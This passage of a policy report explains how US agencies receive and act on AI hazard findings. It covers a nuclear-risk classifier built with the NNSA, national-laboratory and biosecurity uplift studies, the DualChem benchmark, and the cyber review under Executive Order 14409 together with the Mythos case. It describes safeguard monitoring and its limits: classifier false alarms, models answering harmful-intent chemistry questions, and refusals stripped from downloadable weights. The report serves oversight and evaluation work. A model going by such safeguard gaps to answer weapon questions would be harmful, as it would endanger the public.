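4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels and gave feedback. Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

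An indicator can be much less sensitive than the knowledge behind it, because an official can tell a company that questions on a certain subject are worrying without giving the answers. The list still reveals which subjects worry the NNSA, which is presumably why the agency wrote it so carefully. Anthropic said its team was allowed to have the list but did not say that it was unclassified.

| Direction | What passed | What stayed behind |
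|---|---|---|
| Anthropic to the NNSA | Access to Claude, artificial prompts, the classifier's scores | Real user conversations |
| The NNSA to Anthropic | Risk indicators, example prompts, checks on the labels, feedback | Classified information |

Anthropic describes no role for the institute in this work. The company dealt directly with a specialist agency, even though the institute was the government's main point of contact for developers throughout the year in which the company and the agency built the classifier.

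#### What the test figures mean

The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number of artificial prompts at more than 300.

These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning, since every mistake was a missed concerning prompt. If there were exactly 300 prompts, about 219 were concerning, of which the classifier missed 11, and about 81 were benign. Those 81 are a small sample for judging false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of benign conversations would still have a 44% chance of making no mistakes on 81 of them, but would raise about 10,000 false alarms across a million.

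The classifier raised false alarms after Anthropic deployed it on a percentage of Claude's traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about current events. Another Anthropic tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know about the classifier, also sent Claude some deliberately worrying prompts, and the classifier caught them. Anthropic has not published a detection rate for real traffic, which would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

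Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the research organization AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, has called the whole promise "security theater". Khlaaf argues that a model can't do better than its training data, so if Claude's contained no nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. But Morland did not have the secrets either, nor did John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper in 1976 from public information. Khlaaf does have a point about the evidence, because the published figures measure how well the classifier recognizes a topic, not whether Claude could have helped anyone build a weapon. The NNSA and Anthropic have not released the tests that might settle this.

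#### What other developers can use

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for companies that build the most advanced models. It called its partnership with the NNSA a blueprint that any developer could use to build similar safeguards with the agency. It did not say whether it would share the list of indicators, and it may not have been free to, since the NNSA wrote the list. A second developer might therefore need to talk to the NNSA itself, though probably much more briefly.

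The indicators describe conversations and aren't specific to Claude, so they should be just as useful to Google or OpenAI. The institute's 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing in classified environments, which could include testing for nuclear risks. But a filter does little for models with public weights, because anyone can download the model and run it without the filter. Zhang and Henderson also doubt that informal conversations with the government will be enough as smaller developers reach the same capabilities. They want the Energy Department to clarify its side of the process in advance and publish thresholds for when a model raises questions about nuclear secrets.

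#### After the order against Anthropic

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. Agencies had six months to phase it out. A week after the order, an NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). It isn't clear whether testing of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks continued after that review.

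An order against using a company's product does not necessarily stop the government from testing it for danger. The institute very probably renegotiated its own agreement with Anthropic that spring, and NSPM-11 allows waivers for testing arrangements. The Department of Energy had good reason to keep testing, because millions of people could still ask Claude about nuclear weapons even if the department's own staff did not use it.

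Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, are weak evidence in the other direction. The card for Claude 4, from May 2025, has a section on radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, lists chemical and biological tests in its contents but has no nuclear section. This change does not show that the NNSA stopped testing, because Anthropic may have narrowed what it reports or left testing for nuclear risks entirely to the government.

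### The laboratories as recipients

Ten of the Department of Energy's seventeen national laboratories joined the TRAINS Taskforce at its launch, but NIST did not assign tasks to individual laboratories in its announcement. The last column of the table below is a guess at which findings each laboratory would be asked to judge, based on what the laboratory is known for.

| Laboratory | Known for | Likely use in judging AI findings |
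|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Nuclear weapon design, plutonium | Weapon design answers |
| Lawrence Livermore | Nuclear weapon design, supercomputing | Weapon design answers |
| Sandia | Engineering of the non-nuclear parts of weapons | Weapon engineering and safety devices |
| Savannah River | Processing nuclear materials | Production of weapon materials |
| Oak Ridge | Uranium and isotope research, supercomputing | Enrichment, large-scale testing |
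| Pacific Northwest | Detecting nuclear materials and tests | Smuggling and concealment |
| Idaho | Reactors, security of industrial control systems | Reactor misuse, attacks on infrastructure |
| Argonne | Reactor research, supercomputing | Reactor questions, large-scale testing |
| Brookhaven | Nuclear physics data, safeguards | Checking technical claims |
| Lawrence Berkeley | Unclassified basic science, genomics | Unclassified test methods |

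Several of these laboratories also study biological risks, and their work can include advising on defenses as well as testing. Nathan Hodas, one of PNNL's representatives, expected the taskforce to explore the strengths and weaknesses of new AI systems to help determine which safeguards they might need.

Only some of the ten laboratories could routinely handle a finding that contains Restricted Data. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are the weapons laboratories. A December 2025 law, codified in the U.S. Code under *Background investigations of certain personnel at Department of Energy facilities*, requires a background investigation of every employee there who works around Restricted Data or has regular access to a place that contains it. Berkeley, by contrast, does unclassified research. Who will read a nuclear finding therefore depends largely on which laboratory receives it.

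#### What contractor status changes

Contractors run all ten laboratories, so the scientist who reads a developer's report is usually not a federal employee. Contractor staff must still pass an investigation before they can see Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act prohibits the Department of Energy from signing a laboratory contract unless the contractor agrees in writing to deny access to anyone who has not passed. The department's orders on weapon data also become part of the contract, and the contractor must pass the requirements on to its subcontractors.

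No such statute covers a company's confidential information. A Q clearance does not entitle a Livermore physicist to read a developer's trade secrets, and the protection of those secrets depends mainly on the laboratory's contract with the Department of Energy and any nondisclosure agreement.

Developers could also worry about who else the contractor works with. A laboratory may have projects with two rival AI companies, and a contractor may run more than one laboratory. Battelle, a nonprofit research organization, manages several, and PNNL has described an information-sharing platform that they use. PNNL mentioned the platform in connection with AI training for staff, and nothing suggests that developers' findings go there. But a developer that agreed to share a result with one laboratory would want to know whether the agreement covers one team, the whole laboratory or the whole contractor.

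#### Agreements with developers

Laboratories work with outsiders under several standard agreements, and information is shared differently under each. A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) covers joint research by a laboratory and a company. In a Strategic Partnership Project, an outside customer pays a laboratory for work. The customer can be a developer that wants its model tested or another federal agency, so the institute could in principle hire a laboratory this way. A nondisclosure agreement only lets the two sides talk. A software license lets the laboratory's staff use the company's product and might not involve sharing any findings.

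If a developer hired a laboratory directly, the laboratory could learn of a dangerous result before the institute did. An agreement between Commerce and Energy could specify when a laboratory must tell the institute, who pays for the specialists' time, and whether the institute gets the full result or a version without Restricted Data. Now that the 30-day rule of 2024 is gone, these details depend on what the two departments put in writing.

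#### Laboratories that use the models

News that a laboratory "has Claude" usually means its scientists are customers. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that Claude was available across Livermore, which employs nearly 10,000 people, and at Berkeley. A scientist who uses it to fix simulation code learns nothing about the model's hazards. Information mostly flows from the laboratory to the company, because the laboratory is putting its questions into the company's system.

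The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is mainly about this kind of use. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons work at Livermore, describes the plan as an integrated AI platform that draws on federal scientific data, the laboratories, supercomputers, universities, companies and national security sites. Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* reported that the program includes weapons work as well as open science. Anthropic, which announced a partnership with the Department of Energy under the program, presented it as a way to combine the laboratories' data and supercomputers with advanced models. Nothing in these accounts makes a laboratory a recipient of hazard findings.

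Genesis could still affect sharing. It gives the people who know how to test models access to more companies' models, and perhaps contact with more of their engineers. It also makes the Energy Department a large customer of companies whose products the NNSA may have to criticize. And a platform that connects companies with weapons sites needs strong internal access controls, since the August order allows nuclear weapon data only on networks that restrict it to people with the right clearance and a need to know it.

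A user can also come across a finding by accident. For example, a Livermore physicist might ask a commercial model for help with code and get an unrequested paragraph that appears to describe weapon design. Energy's regulations require anyone with access to Restricted Data to submit material that may contain it to an authorized reviewer, so the paragraph goes first to that reviewer, who decides whether it is classified. The rule does not require anyone to tell the company or the institute, and if the paragraph is Restricted Data, the physicist cannot simply forward it to the model's developer.

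## Biological and chemical findings

The obvious place to send a nuclear finding is the Department of Energy, because Congress made nuclear weapons information secret and put that department in control of it. Congress has passed no equivalent law for biology or chemistry. Most of the relevant science is in journals and textbooks, and the first sign of an attack might be an unusual number of sick people at one hospital. If a developer discovers that its model helps people make biological weapons, scientists, doctors, police and soldiers from different departments could all need to respond.

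Governments can limit nuclear weapons by controlling plutonium and enriched uranium. By contrast, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that biological threats come from materials found in nature and the equipment is common, so lack of skill is one of the main barriers for an amateur. No agency is responsible for preventing people from acquiring that skill. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and automated laboratories are together giving new actors capabilities that only state programs used to have.

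The institute leads unclassified testing for biological and chemical hazards, but it can't stockpile drugs or warn hospitals. The rescinded 2024 memorandum assigned three agencies to plan classified tests and required them only to consult the Defense Department, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024).

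### What each agency could do with a finding

Public documents show some of these bodies helping to test models. For most of them, they show only that the body has relevant expertise.

| Body | What it could do with a finding | Public evidence that it receives findings |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Judge whether a model's answers about disease are correct | Member of the TRAINS Taskforce, but no specific finding on record |
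| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Tell doctors and public health laboratories what to look for | None, expertise only |
| Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) | Change which medicines the government buys and stores | None, expertise only |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Prepare to review a new vaccine or treatment quickly | None, expertise only |
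| Homeland Security's weapons of mass destruction and science offices | Adjust detectors, warn local officials, assess threats | The department is in TRAINS, but NIST does not name these offices |
| Defense's chemical and biological programs | Adjust protective equipment and detectors for troops | The department is in TRAINS, but NIST does not name these programs |
| National laboratories | Run tests, including physical experiments | Ten are in TRAINS, and Los Alamos has worked directly with OpenAI |

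NIH was the only health agency at the TRAINS launch and the only one listed in NIST's March 2026 *Artificial Intelligence Update*. Another health agency could be among the members NIST has not named.

NIH is a slightly odd choice if the aim is to prepare for an attack, because other parts of Health and Human Services would handle the emergency. According to ASPR (2026), the FDA regulates vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures, the CDC plans how to use them, and the Strategic National Stockpile stores some of them. The rules for unclassified information would probably allow an NIH scientist who learned something worrying through TRAINS to tell colleagues at the CDC, but nobody has published a procedure for doing so.

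Health agencies can also get access to AI models without getting any findings about them. OpenAI's June 2026 plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, offers its biology models to trusted government science and public health teams for work such as developing treatments and detecting outbreaks. These teams are users, like the Livermore scientists who have Claude. They may notice what the models are good at, but OpenAI does not promise them its test results. It promises to publish high-level findings where this creates no "information hazards", which excludes most of what a specialist would want.

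CISA, the cybersecurity agency, is the only part of Homeland Security that NIST names as a TRAINS member. It has some expertise in chemicals because it used to inspect security at chemical plants, but biology is well outside its usual work. The department's weapons of mass destruction office is better suited to read biological and chemical findings. In 2024 it wrote a report for the president on how AI might help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Either that office or the science directorate, which has laboratories for biological and chemical threats, could be taking part in TRAINS under the department's name.

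Similarly, NIST named the Defense Department's AI office and the NSA, neither of which specializes in germs or poisons. The department's specialists are in places like the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Bunja (2026) reported in *JSTO's SCOUT 26 Forges Future of CBRN Defense* that the agency's chemical and biological department brought more than 100 troops, scientists and industry experts to West Virginia in March 2026 to try out new defensive equipment. ExecutiveGov has also reported a 2026 agreement between Defense and NIH on defense against chemical and biological weapons. Both reports describe expertise and cooperation, but neither is evidence that a developer's finding reaches these programs.

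### The Los Alamos study with OpenAI

The best-documented work on biological risk by a developer and a national laboratory is a small experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The plan, which the laboratory announced in July 2024, was to test how much GPT-4o helped experts with a safe laboratory procedure. OpenAI wanted to include the model's voice and vision features, some of which it had not yet released.

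The researchers dropped voice and video after a trial in which volunteers found them distracting and the model kept telling them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. In the final version, the volunteers were ten laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1, a text-based reasoning model, and the other five had only the internet. Each had up to two attempts at getting bacteria to make a precursor of insulin, a common three-day exercise.

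| Outcome | With o1 | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Chemical analysis confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

These numbers are too small to show much. If o1 had made no difference, chance would still produce a first-attempt gap this large in its favor about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped volunteers who got stuck, which makes the failures harder to interpret. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the results consistent with AI raising people's skills but say the study lacked the statistical power to establish it. Five months before the paper, Los Alamos National Laboratory's newsletter article *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) stated more confidently that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors".

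OpenAI supplied the models and technical advice, while Los Alamos designed the experiment and paid for it from its own research funds. The finding therefore originated in a national laboratory and did not come from the institute. Neither the paper nor the newsletter mentions the institute, NIH or any other agency as a recipient. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* lists the institute and Los Alamos as separate partners.

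#### What later studies found

OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and much stronger models have replaced it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, covers two larger studies that seem to disagree. Models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks in a randomized trial with 153 participants, though the novices made modestly more progress on the intermediate steps. The other study used eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, and novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. Scale AI, which ran that study with SecureBio and two universities, also reported that the novices with AI beat trained experts on several benchmarks.

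The most likely explanation is that AI helps much more with reasoning about biology than with hands-on laboratory work. But the laboratory trial used models that are now more than a generation old, so its result is not very reassuring about the models of late 2026. In April 2026, an unreleased model outscored every human expert on tests of biological knowledge run by SecureBio, a biosecurity research organization.

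An official told only about the laboratory trial would form the opposite impression of AI's biological risk from one told only about the computer tasks, even though both had been given accurate information.

### Government tests of named models

AISI's early tests included biology. In November 2024 it published an evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, done with its British counterpart. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a summary by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, notes that the testers had limited time and resources and that real users would probably find more ways around the model's safeguards.

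A much more recent example is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026). CAISI asked GLM-5.2 and American models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a set of sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI published how often the models answered and in how much detail, but kept the questions private.

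The assessment tested safeguards and "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a long, confident and completely wrong answer would count as a safeguard failure. A doctor at the CDC could learn from it that GLM-5.2 will discuss dangerous biology, but not whether its answers are correct. The assessment has no separate test of chemical weapons. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and remove its refusals, so how often it refuses matters less than what information it can provide.

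Findings about unreleased American models are more sensitive. The institute's public reports on leading models have reportedly stopped, so the main public record is in developers' system cards. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude 4 reported that the American and British institutes had tested Claude Opus 4 before its release for catastrophic risks, including chemical and biological ones. An official at another agency can tell from such a statement that the American institute had access, but not who else in government received the results.

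The cards have also given few details about the developers' own tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a list of what readers need to know to judge a chemical or biological test. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 criteria for any one test, even counting partial credit, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23. These figures are old, and Anthropic's September 2026 card still covers both kinds of test. Some omissions are deliberate, because a full description of a test can reveal the dangerous questions.

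### DualChem

DualChem, which Scale released on October 28, 2026, is the clearest example of government specialists shaping a chemical test. It came out of a research agreement that Scale signed with the institute in February 2025. FedScoop reported that the government chose chemistry as the subject. Sehwag (2026) writes in *Introducing DualChem* that government experts also influenced the test's scope and question categories, but does not name their agencies.

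The benchmark has 600 questions on topics such as designing, making and purifying molecules. All of them are ambiguous, meaning that either an honest chemist or a dangerous one might ask them. Scale tested more than 30 models:

- The average model got about 50% right, and the best got about 67%.
- People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on such tasks without AI and about 48% with it.
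- Models often recognized that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway.
- Their ratings of how dangerous a question was agreed only weakly with experts' ratings.

The improvement among graduates is the most useful number for a health or security agency because it measures how having the model changes a person's performance. It is also the hardest for outsiders to interpret, since a correct answer about purification could help someone trying to make a weapon a great deal or hardly at all.

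The questions have legitimate uses by design, and a model that refused them all would be useless to chemists, so the models' willingness to answer is less worrying than it may sound. FedScoop quoted Sehwag, who led the research, on a subtler problem, which was that the models did not become more likely to refuse as the risk rose and the benefit fell.

Scale has kept the data private so that developers can't train models on the questions. Officials at the institute may well have the results for each question, but there is no public information about who else has them.

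Other government work on chemistry is at an earlier stage. *EAIRA* (2025) describes CHEMRISK, a benchmark that specialists at Lawrence Livermore helped build. It tests what models know about energetic materials, such as explosives. In a preliminary trial, GPT-4o and o1, both now old models, scored 0.6 on questions about making molecules. In May 2026 NIST restarted a chemical and biological security group in its AI consortium, whose members are outside organizations. They are to share ideas about how to test models, which are much less sensitive than test results.

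### How much detail to share

A finding is useful to a health agency only if it includes some technical detail, but that detail must not spread. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists what a dangerous-capability test should establish, including who the attacker is, what tools they already have, which bottleneck the model removes, and how much faster or more reliable the attack becomes.

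The bottleneck is probably the most awkward finding to handle. In the Los Alamos study, five of the six people who failed their first attempt failed on the second day. That is harmless to publish about insulin. If the exercise had involved a dangerous disease, the same sentence would have shown an attacker where to concentrate, but it would also have shown the government which supplies or services to watch.

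#### Sharing only the scores

Benchmark scores are easy to send and give a thief very little information, but they often give the recipient very little too. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information about new models, and that recent progress is concentrated in the difficult tasks. A total score can therefore barely change while the model gets better at the difficult tasks, which are the ones that matter.

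If ASPR learns that a model's score on a virology test rose from 88% to 93%, it can't tell from this whether to buy more of any medicine. The score might still be enough for the institute to decide which models to examine more closely.

#### Sharing the detail with a few cleared specialists

An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argued in 2026 that the United States can't properly assess these threats without shared data, joint analysis and classified tests based on real intelligence. Specialists with clearances could compare a model's answers with what a known group has been trying and failing to do, a comparison no company could make alone.

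This arrangement seems right for judging the threat, but it does less to prepare hospitals. Most of the people who would treat patients have no security clearance, so the specialists can't share the details with them. The specialists also depend on what the developer chose to send. If the report doesn't answer an obvious follow-up question, they can't ask the model themselves.

#### Having the specialists run the test

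The specialists can ask that question if they have direct access to the model, and the answers never have to leave the system it runs on. SecureBio worked this way in April 2026, when it had a week's access to the unreleased model with the biological content filters switched off. Government specialists can probably work this way too, as visiting evaluators under the agreements that NIST announced in May 2026.

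Testing for these risks mainly takes skilled people's time. The Los Alamos study took about seventeen months from announcement to paper, and Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that nobody could repeat such an experiment for every new model. They would prefer to run a few large studies and turn the results into quicker tests. Experts at a January meeting held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) repeatedly complained that testing was falling behind the models, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) says that the country has "woefully underinvested" in the ability to evaluate these risks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* recommends that the institute save effort by giving priority to risks that could cause a pandemic. Chemical weapons, which can't spread from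 person to person, would probably get lower priority as a result.

CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that the institute and TRAINS test biological design tools as well as chatbots. These tools are specialized AI systems for tasks such as designing proteins. They may help trained scientists more than beginners, so testing them would require more scientific expertise than testing chatbots.

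On balance, having specialists run the test is the best of the three options for dangerous biology, because it produces the most reliable judgment and copies the least material. But it only informs the agencies that send someone. The CDC and ASPR would also need a written conclusion covering the kind of disease, how much skill an attacker would still need, and how soon other models are likely to have the same capability.

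*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes another way to condense a finding. NIST, the national laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would agree on a public scale of hazard levels for AI, modeled partly on the CDC's biosafety levels for laboratories. An agency could then tell thousands of people that a model was at a certain level, and they would know which safeguards it required. The stockpile's managers could not tell from the level which drug to buy, so somebody would still have to decide how much more to tell them.

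## Cyber findings

Unlike biological and chemical findings, cyber findings are covered by a published presidential order, Executive Order 14409. Under the order, models that are dangerously good at hacking go to a classified review in which the NSA has the main role. The software flaws that such models find go to a clearinghouse that Treasury runs.

Different people need to see these two kinds of finding. A few dozen officials can act on a model's score on hacking tests, but a software flaw has to be reported to the software's maker, and the fix has to reach everyone who runs the software.

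### The order, step by step

The text that the White House issued puts three officials in joint charge of reviewing models: the Treasury Secretary, the director of the NSA (for the Defense Department) and the director of CISA (for Homeland Security). The procedure has six steps:

1. The three agencies build a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how well a model can hack. They consult the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House, the president's science adviser, and the Commerce Department through the head of NIST.
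2. They work out the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. The NSA's director makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and the director of CISA.
4. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
5. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
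6. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

Only the last three steps are voluntary. The order does not stop the NSA from testing a model its developer never submitted. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

Step 3 is ambiguous because the order mentions "such a determination" straight after an instruction to determine the threshold. The NSA's director might set the threshold, apply it to particular models, or do both. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) describes the director's job as deciding which systems meet the threshold. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), mainly about the reported halt to the institute's public reports, attributes the threshold to the three agencies together.

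Commerce has a smaller role. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) noted that the signed order includes the Commerce Secretary among the officials the three agencies consult, while a draft that Trump rejected in May did not. But the NSA's director does not have to consult Commerce in step 3. The institute can therefore influence how the government builds the test, but it has no guaranteed say in which models count as covered.

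The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch. If a developer planned to give a model to several banks and power companies on September 1 and to everyone else on October 1, the government's period could start on August 2 and would end on September 1. The order doesn't address whether officials keep their access after that. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and according to BGR some in the industry had pushed for 14. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because it let companies take part without delaying releases.

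The order requires government access to come with "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insider risk, the danger that a government employee steals or leaks the model. It also calls for limits on use and disclosure. It leaves the details of these protections and limits to the framework.

The order also sets no procedure for handling dangerous findings. If reviewers discover on day 20 that a model can break into hospital networks, they have no duty to tell the institute and no power under this order to stop the release. They also don't have to send the flaws they find to the clearinghouse. The order does not specify which part of the NSA does the testing. The most likely candidate is its AI Security Center, which the agency created in September 2023 to help secure AI systems and work with industry, and which was responsible for the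 classified cyber tests under NSM-25.

### What is known of the August framework

The framework was due by August 1, and a White House official told reporters that it was complete on time (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The administration briefed selected companies on August 4 and kept the text private. In mid-October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished. Nearly everything known about its contents comes from people who attended the briefings.

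The reported access rules are stricter than anything NIST has published about the institute's agreements. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), under the framework the government would store models in high-security environments, limit employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used them. This is the closest public equivalent to a need-to-know rule for unreleased models, but Axios does not report who would qualify for access. The word "stored" also suggests that the government would hold copies of the models instead of using them on the companies' servers, though a second-hand report is weak evidence for something this important.

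Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testers would then examine roughly what customers would get, but the developer would have little time to change anything.

The framework reportedly defines a covered model differently from the order. The order covers any model whose cyber capabilities exceed a classified threshold, whether or not the public can download it. The framework reportedly covers only closed models with "national security risks", an undefined term. A downloadable model could therefore exceed the NSA's threshold and still fall outside the review. This is odd, because a check before release is especially valuable for a model that nobody can recall once people have downloaded it. According to *SCOOP* (Mitchell 2026), a report for the Daily Signal, officials told the industry they were considering extending the framework to downloadable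 models.

#### Who has joined

No official list of participants is public. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the August 4 meeting, and Mitchell adds Google. An article on the AI Now Institute's website names the same six large companies as participants in the process. None of these lists includes xAI, which has a testing agreement with the institute.

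Later in August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was in many conversations with developers. He did not name the companies or say whether any had provided an unreleased model, a bigger step than attending a briefing or agreeing in principle. Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that the program was fully operating.

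Semafor reported industry concerns that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a "trusted partner". This matters to developers that already share models with the British institute.

In late September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord is separate from the framework, and signing it does not show that a company submits models for review.

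### The clearinghouse

The order gave Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle. Treasury manages it with support from the Defense Department, Homeland Security and CISA. Makers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, also take part.

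The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes how a flaw is supposed to move through it:

1. A company, software maintainer or agency submits the flaw.
2. Staff check that it is real and that nobody else is already working on it.
3. Engineers from industry and government rank the flaws and work on fixes.
4. The clearinghouse distributes the information and patches to the organizations that need them.

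Some flaws come from the clearinghouse's own searches, for which officials planned to use closed models including Anthropic's Mythos.

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build the intake platform. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* calls the platform new and, like The Record, gives its acronym as VINTS. But its full name, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, is the same as that of VINCE, which the institute launched in 2020 for reporting flaws and coordinating repairs. Gold Eagle is very probably using VINCE or an extension of it. If so, security researchers will already know how to use part of the system.

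In July, officials said the Gold Eagle clearinghouse was already receiving and validating flaws, but they were still creating a way to distribute them without leaks. The government does not appear to have published how many flaws Gold Eagle has received, how many it has fixed or how long a fix takes. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the program could help organizations decide what to patch first.

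Volume is likely to be the main difficulty. If a model found 3,000 flaws and engineers could validate 20 each working day, validating them all would take 150 working days, or about seven months. Ranking the flaws would let engineers validate the worst ones first, but the rest would stay in a single queue that foreign intelligence services would want to read. It is not public who at the NSA or elsewhere in the Defense Department can see that queue.

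### The Mythos case

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the government two months before there was any order to follow. In April 2026, the company announced that the model could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications by itself. Anthropic held it back from general release and gave it to about 50 organizations so they could fix their software first. According to the record, the company dealt with several parts of the government at once over this urgent, sensitive finding.

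| Date in 2026 | What the record shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the model to officials in Washington | Which officials heard first, and whether they received test results |
| April 17 | Amodei meets Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles | What information changed hands |
| By April 19 | The NSA is using the model | When its access began, and on what terms |
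| By April 28 | The institute also has access, but CISA does not | Whether CISA received findings without the model |
| Late April | The National Cyber Director's office holds two meetings with industry about such models | What officials told the companies |
| June 12 | Commerce restricts two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | The evidence behind the decision |
| June 26 | The government lets a small group use Mythos 5 again | How officials chose the group |

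The first row depends on Sacks, who said Amodei "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Sacks is a critic of Anthropic and was speaking two months later, so Amodei may have put it quite differently.

Who had access to Mythos in April shows how little the institute's position as first contact mattered in an emergency. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using the model even though its parent department had blacklisted Anthropic. CISA did not have it, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through Britain's AI Security Institute, an arrangement an outsider might have expected in Washington too.

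#### Treasury and the banks

How the banks learned of the danger is only partly documented. Earlier in April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, reportedly called the heads of several large banks to a meeting about the model. Treasury had therefore heard about the danger before Bessent met Amodei on April 17, but no official account shows whether the warning came from Anthropic, the NSA, the institute or a bank. At least one bank, JPMorgan Chase, could learn of the danger without Treasury because it was among the first organizations to receive the model from Anthropic.

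A bank that is warned that AI can now find flaws quickly can speed up its patching, while a bank with access to the model can use it to look for its own flaws. A small bank with neither depends on its software suppliers. Treasury's early involvement may explain why it got the clearinghouse, although there was little precedent for putting one in a department that manages public money. The law firm K&L Gates (2026) thought Treasury's statements about Gold Eagle suggested an early emphasis on financial institutions.

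#### What the government asked for

The government's known requests were mostly about who else could use the model. When Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organizations to the preview, the White House objected, citing national security and doubts that the company had enough computing power to serve everyone. By June, 150 organizations had the preview, according to Breaking Defense, so some expansion seems to have gone ahead.

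The June export controls were far more forceful, barring foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. They also caused parts of the NSA to temporarily lose access to Mythos 5. Two weeks later, the administration let Anthropic restore access to the model for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

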